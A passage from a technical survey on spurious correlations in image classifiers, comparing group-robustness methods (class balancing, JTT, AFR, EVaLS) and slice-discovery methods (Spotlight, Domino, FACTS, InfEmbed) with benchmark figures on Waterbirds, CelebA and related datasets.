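On average, retraining with balanced classes reaches 94% of DFR's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without any balancing. But two of the datasets are poor tests of class balancing. In the held-out Waterbirds images, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. MultiNLI's classes are already the same size, so balancing them changes nothing. Without Waterbirds, the two averages are about 91% and 70%.

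On CelebA, sampling equally from blond and non-blond faces raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 3.0%, but 94% of the blond faces are still women. Worst-group accuracy rises by 32 points even though the procedure does not distinguish men from women. Only the remaining 13 points, which separate class balancing from DFR's 87.0%, depend on knowing the groups. A method that finds hidden groups should therefore beat class balancing, not just standard training, before anyone credits its success to the groups.

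JTT doesn't always pass this test. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that giving more weight to rare classes during ordinary training scored 2.1 points higher than JTT on average and was 1.9 times as fast. But the results differ between datasets. In the published results that LaBonte and colleagues collected, JTT has a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on Waterbirds, against 74.5% for class reweighting, while class reweighting is slightly ahead on CelebA and MultiNLI. So on Waterbirds, at least, JTT's error set adds something beyond the class labels.

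Even when the group does matter, a method may not need to find much of it. LaBonte and colleagues started with group-balanced held-out data and replaced some of the worst group with other examples from the same class. For CelebA, the full set had 92 faces from each group, so keeping a quarter of the blond men left 23 of them and 161 blond women. Averaged over the four datasets, keeping a quarter of the worst-group examples gave 67% of the total improvement over standard training.

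Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues give a more direct example of repair without identification. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains a standard model on 80% of the training data and retrains its last layer on the other 20%, with weights

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability the first model gives to the true label, $\beta_{y_i}$ corrects for the size of the class, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favour poorly predicted examples. With $\gamma = 4.4$, a waterbird with $\hat{p} = 0.05$ counts about 52 times as much as one with $\hat{p} = 0.95$. On Waterbirds, this setting gives the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is fairly close to balanced.

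No value of $\gamma$ came close to balancing the groups on CelebA. To find out whether a better formula existed, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues trained a neural network to produce balanced weights from the first model's predictions and the class labels. It also failed, which is strong evidence that these inputs don't contain enough information to separate the groups. Still, AFR reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.0% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% for standard training and 86% for retraining the last layer with truly balanced weights. AFR therefore achieved most of the improvement without being able to pick out the blond men.

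### The group labels in the validation set

JTT needs no group labels for its training data, but it does require choosing when to stop training the first model and how many times to repeat the examples that model misclassified. Liu and colleagues tuned both settings using a validation set with group labels, then tuned them again using only average accuracy. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of the resulting models.

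| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, leaving it with almost the same scores as the standard models that Sohoni and colleagues selected by average accuracy (63.3% and 40.3%). This makes sense because JTT is identical to standard training under some settings. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, both of which make it easier to memorise the minority examples.

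The validation set also contains more information about the minority groups than its size suggests. Waterbirds has only a quarter as many validation images as training images, but 599 of the 1,199 validation images come from the minority groups, compared with 240 in training. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, and the training set has 56. Anyone who labels the groups in the validation set therefore labels more minority images than the training set contains.

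Fewer labels can be enough. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT on random fractions of the validation set:

| Share of validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| 1/5 | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| 1/10 | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| 1/20 | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The smallest Waterbirds set has about 60 images and perhaps seven waterbirds on land, so a single image can change the measured accuracy on that group by about 15 points. JTT did as well as before with the smallest CelebA set, which has 993 faces but only about nine blond men. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly the full improvement with five labelled images. With the same five images, DFR did worse than standard training because it had to train on them, whereas AFR used them only to choose its settings.

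But labelling even five images by group requires knowing what the shortcut is, and this is unknown when a group is hidden. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A small validation set is also riskier when it is used to choose among many settings. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, most validation sets had only two images from each minority group, so measured accuracy on each of those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model could score perfectly by luck, and validation rankings were often misleading about which model would do best on new images.

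The study also replaced the true group labels with labels from SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which clusters heatmaps as ExMap does. In one experiment, the task was to recognise smiling faces and the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark. Only 6 of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. One repair method, which penalises a network for sensitivity to the shortcut, averaged 68.7% accuracy across the four groups with the true group labels and 57.0% with SpRAy's.

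Yet one of the 20 candidates that ranked highest on validation data under SpRAy's labels did about as well on the test images as the best model trained with true labels. A good repair was still possible with the wrong labels, but they led to the wrong model being chosen. In the same experiment, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 40.8% with SpRAy's groups and 4.8% with the true ones. The difference may be mostly due to chance, since the validation set was tiny, but it shows that a single score can be a very misleading measure of the quality of the groups.

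### Can we choose a model without group labels?

The simplest substitute is accuracy on the worst class, which requires only ordinary labels. *Change is Hard* compared many selection rules on 12 datasets, and selecting by worst-class accuracy did best on ten. On average, it gave worst-group accuracy 2.4% lower than selection using true groups. However, a small average loss doesn't guarantee that a particular method keeps its advantage. In the same benchmark, JTT tuned without group labels was only about two points better than standard training on Waterbirds.

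*Just Mix Once* (2022) reports a better preliminary result for a method similar to JTT. On a bird dataset, the method tuned for average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy only about 5% below that of JTT tuned with group labels.

GEORGE uses its clusters to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training). It applies the clustering from the training data to the validation data and keeps the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on its worst cluster. Sohoni and colleagues compared this rule with choosing checkpoints by the true groups.

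| Rule for choosing GEORGE's checkpoint | Waterbirds | U-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Worst cluster, validation data reweighted to training proportions | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| Worst cluster, validation data as collected | 83.3% | 95.7% |
| Worst true group | 83.8% | 96.3% |

On Waterbirds, the clusters are almost as good as true labels if the validation data keep their original proportions, but 7.6 points worse if Sohoni and colleagues reweight the data to match training. Cluster purity explains much of this difference. In the training data, the cluster that best matches waterbirds on land also contains about a fifth of the waterbirds on water, and only 19% of the cluster is waterbirds on land. The validation set has 133 waterbirds on each background, so if the clustering works equally well there, the cluster would contain about 121 on land and 27 on water, and 82% of it would be waterbirds on land.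 Accuracy on the cluster would then be a good guide to accuracy on the group.

The 83.3% was reached without group labels, but with help from a validation set that someone had balanced by background. A hospital that doesn't know chest drains matter can't balance its X-rays by them. The 76.2% is the more realistic figure for a shortcut nobody knows about. Using the true groups to choose the checkpoint also raised standard training from 63.3% to 68.8%, without any group discovery.

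Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, try to avoid group labels at every stage. Their method, EVaLS, starts with a standard model and divides the held-out data in two. It takes the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss examples in each class from the first part and retrains the last layer on them. High-loss examples come disproportionately from the minority and low-loss ones from the majority, so combining them can give a roughly balanced set.

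Whether a balanced set exists depends on how the model's scores are distributed. Ghaznavi and colleagues assume that, within a class, the scores of the minority and majority follow bell curves with means $\mu_{\min}$ and $\mu_{\text{maj}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\text{maj}}$. If the minority's scores are more spread out, some pair of cut-offs at the two ends always gives equal numbers from both groups. If the majority's are more spread out, one of the conditions is

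$$\varepsilon \ge \text{sigmoid}\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_{\text{maj}} - \mu_{\min})^2}{2(\sigma_{\text{maj}}^2 - \sigma_{\min}^2)} - \log\frac{\sigma_{\text{maj}}}{\sigma_{\min}}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the minority's share of the class. For a 5% minority with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1, the means must be at least about 2.5 apart. The result doesn't give the cut-offs themselves, so EVaLS still has to choose $k$ by testing the retrained models.

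EVaLS chooses its settings on the second part of the held-out data. EIIL splits these examples into two environments by searching for a division on which the model fails. EVaLS then splits each environment by class and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on the worst of these subsets. The table compares this rule with selection by true groups, with the same loss-based sampling in both cases.

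| Dataset | Standard training | EVaLS, inferred environments | EVaLS, true groups for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

The environments don't have to isolate the minority. On datasets with shortcuts, the minority's share of a class differed by an average of only 28.7 percentage points between the two environments, which is roughly the gap between 10% in one and 39% in the other. A difference that small doesn't identify the group well, but it can be enough to tell which of several models relies less on the shortcut. Ghaznavi and colleagues even had some success in several cases with environments based on the mistakes of a random, untrained last layer.

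Selection fails when the environments barely differ. The difference was 0.8 points for the minority class in CivilComments, and 1.1 and 1.9 points for two of the classes in MultiNLI. Ghaznavi and colleagues therefore didn't apply the version without group labels to these datasets. A user who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't measure this difference, because that requires the true groups.

Other methods construct stand-in groups differently. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) also applies clusters from the training data to the validation set. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) uses a deliberately biased model and computes

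$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,y_b} \text{accuracy on examples with label } y \text{ and biased prediction } y_b,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. Waterbirds that the biased model calls landbirds count as much as those it gets right, however few there are. As with an error set, this works only if the biased model follows the shortcut.

Garg and colleagues' classifier has easy and hard outputs. They group validation images by the output it predicts and take the lowest accuracy in any group. A waterbird on land that the model mistakes for an easy landbird therefore falls into a group with hundreds of correctly classified landbirds, so the error has little effect on the group's accuracy. They still report that the measure closely tracks true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks.

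### Which comparisons really exclude group labels?

Recent papers differ on which methods count as working without group labels. *NeuronTune* (2025) divides methods into supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised, and classes those that infer groups from misclassified examples, as JTT does, as semi-supervised. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists JTT among the methods that do not rely on group annotations. It also takes results from the original papers when available, so a JTT score that depended on group labels for tuning can appear beside one that didn't.

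The 2026 comparison by Garg and colleagues is clearer because it marks separately whether each method uses group labels for training and for validation. JTT, EIIL and DFR use them for validation, while GEORGE, ExMap and the new method use none. But many of the results come from earlier papers with different training procedures. The comparison can show that label-free methods sometimes score well, but it can't reliably rank them or separate the effects of better groups and better tuning.

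### When the test leaves out a shortcut

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has defined. Ghaznavi and colleagues built a dataset to test what happens when some groups are left undefined. Each image has an everyday photograph at the top, which determines the label, and a coloured digit or item of clothing at the bottom. Both the type and the colour of the bottom object are correlated with the label, but only the type is annotated in the training and validation data.

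When DFR had group labels for the type of object but not its colour, it balanced the labelled groups and still relied on colour. With colour matching the class label 95% of the time, its worst-group accuracy on groups defined by both shortcuts was 34.55% lower than when it had labels for both. EVaLS did better than DFR when it used the incomplete group labels only to select a model, and better still when it used inferred environments instead. Selecting with the known labels favoured models that had stopped relying on the type of object, whether or not they still relied on its colour.

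## How does slice discovery with image-text embeddings work?

Slice discovery finds a few sets of images on which the classifier does badly, ideally with a short description of each, for a person to inspect. The methods described so far mostly produce groups for a training algorithm instead. Domino, published in 2022, finds these sets by clustering images in an embedding shared with text, then uses the same embedding to name them. Later work still uses it as a baseline.

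### The problem, stated formally

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes a trained classifier and a labelled dataset and produces a set of slicing functions. Each function uses an example and its label to decide whether the example belongs to a particular slice. The dataset should be separate from the training data because a deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) points out.

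A useful slice must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that its examples share something a person would recognise. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The set of all mistakes has an error rate of 100%, but its examples may have nothing in common, while the classifier may do well on a coherent set such as all landbirds.

*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows why looking through a classifier's mistakes is often not enough. They tested how well a standard image network told cars from other objects in 50,000 photographs. It is hard to see a pattern in the network's 155 mistakes, several of which were really labelling errors. Domino's slices included car interiors, racecars and police vehicles, though one slice had no visible theme. How much a slice matters depends on the user. A driverless-car company may not care about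 car interiors, while a sports broadcaster would care a lot about racecars (Stanford AI Lab, *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings*).

To score a method, we need slices that are known in advance. Suppose the classifier does badly on the true slices $S^{(1)}, \dots, S^{(k)}$. The method succeeds if, for every true slice $S^{(u)}$, it returns some slicing function $\psi^{(v)}$ with

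$$P\big(S^{(u)} = 1 \,\big|\, \psi^{(v)} = 1\big) > \beta,$$

where $\beta$ is a chosen threshold. This is a requirement on precision only, so a slicing function can pass while missing most of the slice.

### Spotlight: one dense region of high loss

Domino builds on Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*. Spotlight searches a classifier's penultimate-layer features for a compact region where the average loss is high. The region has a centre $\mu$ and a setting $\tau$ that controls how tightly it is focused. An example with features $z_i$ gets the weight

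$$k_i = \max\big(1 - \tau \lVert z_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\big),$$

which is 1 at the centre and falls to zero further out. Spotlight then chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to solve

$$\max_{\mu, \tau} \; \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge m.$$

Without the minimum size $m$, the best region would be a single example with a very high loss. d'Eon and colleagues set $m$ to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, after finding that smaller regions showed no clear theme and larger ones were too broad. To find a second region, Spotlight lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

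The compactness requirement changes which errors surface. In a set of Amazon reviews, the reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, such as a scathing review with a four- or five-star rating. The first spotlight instead contained reviews in Spanish, which the English-trained model consistently classified as negative.

D'Eon and colleagues warn that Spotlight may fail on a model that has learned a shortcut. If a Waterbirds model represents only the background, it maps all birds on land to the same place in its feature space. Very few of those are waterbirds, so the average loss there is low and no choice of region can separate the failures from the successes around them. Later results on Waterbirds fit this warning. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, looked at the ten most typical images in each of Spotlight's regions. Even in the regions that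 best matched the minority groups, only 5% of these images belonged to those groups.

### Domino's first two steps: embed and cluster

Domino differs from Spotlight in both its features and its clustering. It replaces the classifier's own features with a cross-modal embedding, which places inputs and text in a single space. For everyday photographs this is CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP is less suitable for specialised data, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained equivalents on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and on 6,254 EEG recordings (measurements of electrical activity in the brain) paired with neurologists' reports.

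Domino uses an embedding from a separate network, so it needs only predictions from the classifier and can work on a model that a company offers only through an online interface. It also needs the true labels.

The second step fits a mixture model. Like GEORGE's, it describes the embeddings as several bell-shaped clouds, but each cluster $j$ also has its own distribution of true labels and its own distribution of predicted labels. The fit maximises the log-likelihood

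$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\; P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

where $P(S_j)$ is the cluster's share of the data, $z_i$ the embedding, $y_i$ the true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction. The fitting algorithm alternates between two steps. It uses the current clusters to compute how probably each example belongs to each one, then uses those probabilities as weights to update the clusters.

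Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the loss to the embedding as one more number and clustering as usual often fails, probably because one number has little influence among so many. Separate terms for label and prediction can also distinguish a landbird mistaken for a waterbird from the reverse error, which the loss alone can't.

The weight $\gamma$ deals with the first problem. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers and treats them as independent within a cluster, so $P(z_i \mid S_j)$ is a product of 128 factors. If each factor is 20% larger for one cluster than for another, the product is about 14 billion times larger. A label with a probability of 90% in one cluster and 10% in the other changes the ratio by a factor of only 9. With $\gamma = 10$, that factor becomes $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, so the label can influence the clustering on a scale similar to the embedding.

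A larger $\gamma$ therefore favours slices with many errors over slices whose examples look alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 in their main experiments and 40 for the car example. They advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them. Domino's software documentation lists a default of 1.

### An example with four clusters

Suppose that a bird classifier relies mostly on the background, and that the embedding is a single number, about −2 for land and +2 for water, with a standard deviation of 1 in every cluster. Partway through fitting, the clusters might look like this:

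| Cluster | Share of images | Average embedding | True label "waterbird" | Predicted "waterbird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −2 | 5% | 5% |
| B | 20% | +2 | 95% | 95% |
| C | 5% | −2 | 90% | 10% |
| D | 5% | +2 | 10% | 90% |

Take a gull in a forest, with an embedding of −2, that the classifier calls a landbird. B and D are too far away to matter, and the embedding fits A and C equally well. If we ignore the labels ($\gamma = 0$), only the sizes of the clusters count, and the gull belongs to C with a probability of 7%. With $\gamma = 1$, the scores are

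$$\text{A: } 0.70 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.033, \qquad \text{C: } 0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.041,$$

so the probability of C rises to 55%. With $\gamma = 10$, it is practically 100%.

Suppose the classifier also calls a gull on a lake, with an embedding of +2, a landbird. With $\gamma = 1$, the gull belongs to B with a probability of about 95%, because its background matches B's. With $\gamma = 10$, it moves to C, the only cluster where the classifier usually makes this mistake. C then contains more errors, but its images no longer share a background.

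After fitting, Domino sums the absolute differences between each cluster's predicted and true labels over the classes, then returns the clusters with the largest gaps. The gap is 0 for A and B and |0.1 − 0.9| + |0.9 − 0.1| = 1.6 for C and D, so Domino would return C and D. In the real experiments, it fits 25 clusters.

This ranking can miss a cluster whose errors cancel out. If a cluster were half waterbirds and half landbirds, all misclassified, both the true and the predicted shares would be 50% and the gap would be zero. (PlaneSpot, a later method, ranks clusters directly by their errors.) Domino makes such mixed clusters less likely by starting from the confusion matrix, the table that counts examples by true and predicted label. At the start of fitting, almost all the examples in a cluster come from a single cell of this table.

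### Naming a slice

The third step compares each slice with a list of phrases. Domino averages the image embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result:

$$\arg\max_{t} \; z_t \cdot \big(\bar{z}_{\text{slice}} - \bar{z}_{\text{class}}\big).$$

The subtraction removes what the slice shares with the rest of its class. We can show this in the example by adding a second number to the embedding, +3 for a waterbird and −3 for a landbird. Cluster C, which is 90% waterbirds, then averages (−2, 2.4), and the average waterbird in the whole dataset is at about (0.8, 3). We place "a photo of a forest" at (−1, 0) and "a photo of a gull" at (0, 1).

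| | Score for "forest" | Score for "gull" |
|---|---|---|
| Slice average | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Slice average minus class average | 2.8 | −0.6 |

The subtraction makes Domino describe the slice by the forest. Otherwise, it would describe the slice as gulls, which would not explain why the classifier fails.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of their shared space. Subtracting one image average from another may also help because it cancels any offset that all images share.

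The phrases can come from outside the dataset. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the phrase "a photo of ...". For the celebrity faces of CelebA, they wrote thirty templates and had a language model fill in the blanks. For the medical data, they used text from doctors' reports. Domino can describe a slice only with the phrases it is given. If no report mentions a chest drain, Domino can still return a slice of X-rays without chest drains, but it has no phrase to describe what they have in common.

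### A benchmark of 1,235 planted failures

A few convincing slices don't show how many the method missed, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built datasets that would make a classifier fail in a known way. In one, they selected celebrity photographs so that wearing a necktie had a correlation of 0.8 with wearing glasses, and trained a network to detect neckties. The network correctly classified 99.1% of all people without a tie, but only about half of the people without a tie who wore glasses. Domino received the photographs, labels and predictions, but no information about glasses.

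The benchmark has three kinds of slice:

- **Rare slices** are subclasses that make up only 1% to 10% of their class in the training data.
- **Correlation slices** are the exceptions to a shortcut, such as people with glasses and no tie. The correlation between shortcut and label ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.
- **Noisy-label slices** are subclasses in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

Eyuboglu and colleagues kept a setting only if the trained network's accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere. That left 1,235:

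| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs and faces | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

More than half of the settings involve shortcuts, but these are fairly weak by the standards of this literature. In the Waterbirds training data, the correlation between bird and background is 0.87, higher than any shortcut correlation in the benchmark.

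A trained network can also have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that found one would get no credit for it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore added simulated models, which are random predictions with chosen error rates. For photographs, a simulated model is right 40% of the time on the planted slice and 75% elsewhere. Its other errors fall at random, so there should be no second slice to find.

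### Precision-at-10

The main score is precision-at-10. For each slice that a method returns, we rank new test images by how strongly the method assigns them to it, take the top ten, and count how many belong to the planted slice. The score is the result for the best-matching slice:

$$\max_{j} \; \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\big[x_{j,r} \in S^{*}\big],$$

where $x_{j,r}$ is the image ranked $r$ in slice $j$ and $S^*$ is the planted slice. In the necktie example, all of the top ten wore glasses and no tie, for a score of 100%.

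Looking at only ten images makes some sense, because a person inspecting a slice will probably start with the most typical ones. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), which evaluates slice discovery methods with human judges, also orders the images in Domino's slices by how well they fit the cluster.

But the score doesn't measure the rest of the slice. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino on an ordinary Waterbirds network, 53% of the top ten images belonged to the minority group that the slice was supposed to match, compared with 5% of all the images in those slices. Someone looking at the top images would have a fair chance of noticing the background, but the full slice would be a poor list of examples to relabel or retrain on.

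Taking the best match also raises the score a little by luck. If the planted slice is 5% of the data and a method returns five random sets, the expected score is about 13%. For a weak shortcut, random sets score much higher. If the label and the shortcut are each present in half of the images and their correlation is 0.2, they disagree in 40% of images, so a random top ten would contain four exceptions on average.

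Eyuboglu and colleagues planted failures in the benchmark's 1,235 slices. By the benchmark's criterion, Domino identified 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

In 2025, Yu and colleagues reran Domino on 886 publicly available settings from the benchmark, all based on CelebA or ImageNet. Its average precision-at-10 was 52.5% on rare slices, 51.7% on noisy-label slices and 36.2% on correlation slices. Spotlight scored 28.7%, 43.2% and 32.3% on the same three types, so Domino's advantage was large on rare slices and small on correlation slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found rare slices the hardest overall, so the order of difficulty seems to depend on the settings and methods compared.

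### Does the text in the embedding help?

To test the embedding separately, Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's clustering and changed only the features. With simulated models, the cross-modal embeddings did best on all three kinds of data. The table shows average precision-at-10.

| Data | Cross-modal embedding | Best embedding without text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs and faces | 57% (CLIP) | about 48% (BiT) |
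| Chest X-rays | 77% (ConVIRT) | 70% (BiT) |
| EEG recordings | 70% | 53% |

(ConVIRT is one of the two embeddings they trained on X-rays and reports. The EEG comparison rests on only 30 settings.)

On photographs, CLIP did no better than BiT at finding slices in the errors of trained models, which are the realistic case. BiT learned from images alone, so the text seems to have added nothing here. The shorter summary from Stanford AI Lab reports an advantage of at least 9 points for cross-modal embeddings and omits this exception. CLIP still has one practical advantage over BiT because it can compare a slice with phrases.

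On average, both CLIP and BiT scored nearly 15 points higher than the trained classifier's own features. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, which are relevant to shortcuts, and on chest X-rays the classifier's own features were competitive with the cross-modal ones.

Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute this to what the classifier has learned to represent. A network that uses glasses to predict neckties has to represent glasses, so its features are likely to separate people with and without them. A network that fails on a rare subclass may do so because it never learned to represent what distinguishes that subclass. An outside embedding such as CLIP or BiT can supply the missing distinction. The classifier's own features are therefore more useful for finding failures where it has learned the wrong thing than where it has failed to learn something.

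### When the confusion matrix is enough

Eyuboglu and colleagues also kept the CLIP embedding fixed and compared clustering methods. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 64%, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. But a baseline that ignores the embedding and returns the cells of the confusion matrix beat Domino on correlation slices in photographs. It also did well on correlation slices in the X-ray and EEG data.

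If a classifier follows a shortcut perfectly, its prediction always matches the value of the shortcut. Each cell of the confusion matrix is defined by true label and prediction, and each group by true label and shortcut value, so the cells and the groups are the same sets. For the background-only Waterbirds model, the cell "true waterbird, predicted landbird" contains exactly the 56 waterbirds on land. A real network follows the shortcut less closely, so its cells mix examples from different groups.

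The same split reveals little about a rare subclass, because the classifier makes the same kind of error on other members of the class. Suppose a subclass is 5% of its class, and the classifier misses 60% of the subclass and 25% of the rest, which are the error rates of the simulated photograph models. Of 1,000 examples in the class, it misses 30 from the subclass and about 238 others, so only 11% of the errors are from the subclass. Separating them from the other errors requires information about what the images look like, which the embedding provides.

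The embedding may even make it harder to find correlation slices. Domino starts from the cells of the confusion matrix but fits 25 clusters, or about six per cell when there are two classes. CLIP also represents age, pose, hair and lighting, and the clusters can form around any of these. Dividing a cell that already matches the slice well can improve the match only slightly, and can produce a cluster with a different theme. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong.

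The two error cells contain the classifier's mistakes, split by true label, so the baseline has the same strengths and limits as an error set.

### How often is the name right?

A cell of the confusion matrix doesn't explain the errors in it, so someone who looks at a hundred false alarms for neckties still has to notice the glasses. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often Domino would have given the planted slice's own name or a dictionary synonym. They did this only for photographs and faces, where the list contained thousands of phrases.

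| | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name ranked first | 34.7% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| Correct name in the top ten | 57.4% | 55.4% | 48.7% |

Picking the right word out of thousands in 41% of shortcut settings is impressive. In a real search, though, nobody knows the right word in advance, and a wrong one looks just as plausible. Someone has to check the word against the images or, better, collect new images that fit it and measure the classifier's accuracy on them.

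The naming step works on any set of images, so it could also describe a cell of the confusion matrix. Konforti and colleagues applied it to slices found by their own concept-based method. The classifier distinguished men from women, and Domino's description of one slice of misclassified women included the word "man". The subtraction may be responsible. If the CLIP embeddings of the women in the slice are closer to those of men than the average woman's embedding is, subtracting that average leaves a direction that points towards men. The word then describes the classifier's mistake without indicating what in the photographs caused it.

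## How have later methods changed the way slices are found and named?

Most methods since Domino still group examples and describe the groups, but they change what they group by or where the descriptions come from.

### Making the shortcut stand out first

A standard network's outputs don't separate the groups cleanly, so *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible, then clusters the images using that network's outputs.

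This network is trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which limits its capacity to learn anything but the easiest pattern. FACTS tries several penalties and keeps the one that makes the predicted probability of the true label vary most within each class. If the network relies on the background, this probability is high for waterbirds on water and low for waterbirds on land, so the variance is large. The rule needs no group labels, but a class with many difficult images could also have a high variance.

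FACTS then fits a mixture model to each class separately, maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\; P(z_i \mid S_j)\; P(b_i \mid S_j)^{\alpha},$$

where $z_i$ is the CLIP embedding, $b_i$ the class scores from the biased network and $\alpha$ their weight. Domino uses only the predicted label, so it treats a waterbird with a probability of 0.51 like one with 0.99. The scores preserve this difference, which can help FACTS group minority images that the network happens to classify correctly.

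The benefit is clearest on NICO++, a set of photographs in which each of six classes usually appears in its own context, such as grass or water, leaving five minority groups per class. With a 95% correlation between class and context, FACTS had a precision-at-10 of 62% and Domino had 27%. When Yenamandra and colleagues replaced the scores with predicted labels, precision fell to 38%. Without CLIP, precision was still 58%, so most of the useful information came from the biased network.

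The penalty changed what the network learned. On the training data, the accuracy gap between the majority and minority groups was 0.1 points for a standard network and 23 points for the penalised one. The generalised loss from Learning from Failure has the same purpose, but on this dataset it was no better than ordinary training at ranking minority images first.

FACTS and Domino both scored 100% on the standard Waterbirds test set, where half of the birds have the misleading background. Konforti and colleagues measured 53% for Domino, but they drew their validation images from the training data, where only about 5% of the birds have that background.

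Like JTT, FACTS assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the real task. It also assumes that each image contains at most one shortcut.

### Grouping errors by their source in the training data

A classifier can misclassify two similar images for different reasons. It might get one gull in a forest wrong because of the trees, and another because it resembles a pale landbird in the training data. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, try to separate such cases with InfEmbed, a method that treats two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples contributed to them.

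To measure this, InfEmbed uses influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on a test example $z$ would change if we removed a training example $z'$ and retrained:

$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

Here, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A test example has one influence value for every training example. InfEmbed compresses this long list into about 100 numbers and groups the test examples by k-means, a standard clustering method.

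A simplified case shows why this groups errors together. If we consider only the last layer and ignore $H$, the similarity of two examples is

$$(y - p)^\top (y' - p') \; \cdot \; x^\top x',$$

where $y$ is the true label written as 1s and 0s, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $x$ the penultimate-layer features. Suppose the network gives "landbird" a probability of 0.9 for two waterbirds in a forest. The first factor is then 1.62. Between one of these and a waterbird that the network gets right with a probability of 0.95, it is only 0.09. For a landbird that the network mistakes for a waterbird with the same confidence, it is −1.62. InfEmbed can therefore separate kinds of error without a setting like Domino's $\gamma$.

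Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on trained models from Domino's benchmark. Each cell gives precision-at-10 for Domino, then InfEmbed.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs and faces | 40% / 65% | 45% / 55% | 60% / 67% |
| Chest X-rays | 39% / 57% | 60% / 62% | 58% / 73% |
| EEG recordings | 60% / 64% | 55% / 65% | 90% / 81% |

InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine comparisons, but by only two points on shortcuts in chest X-rays.

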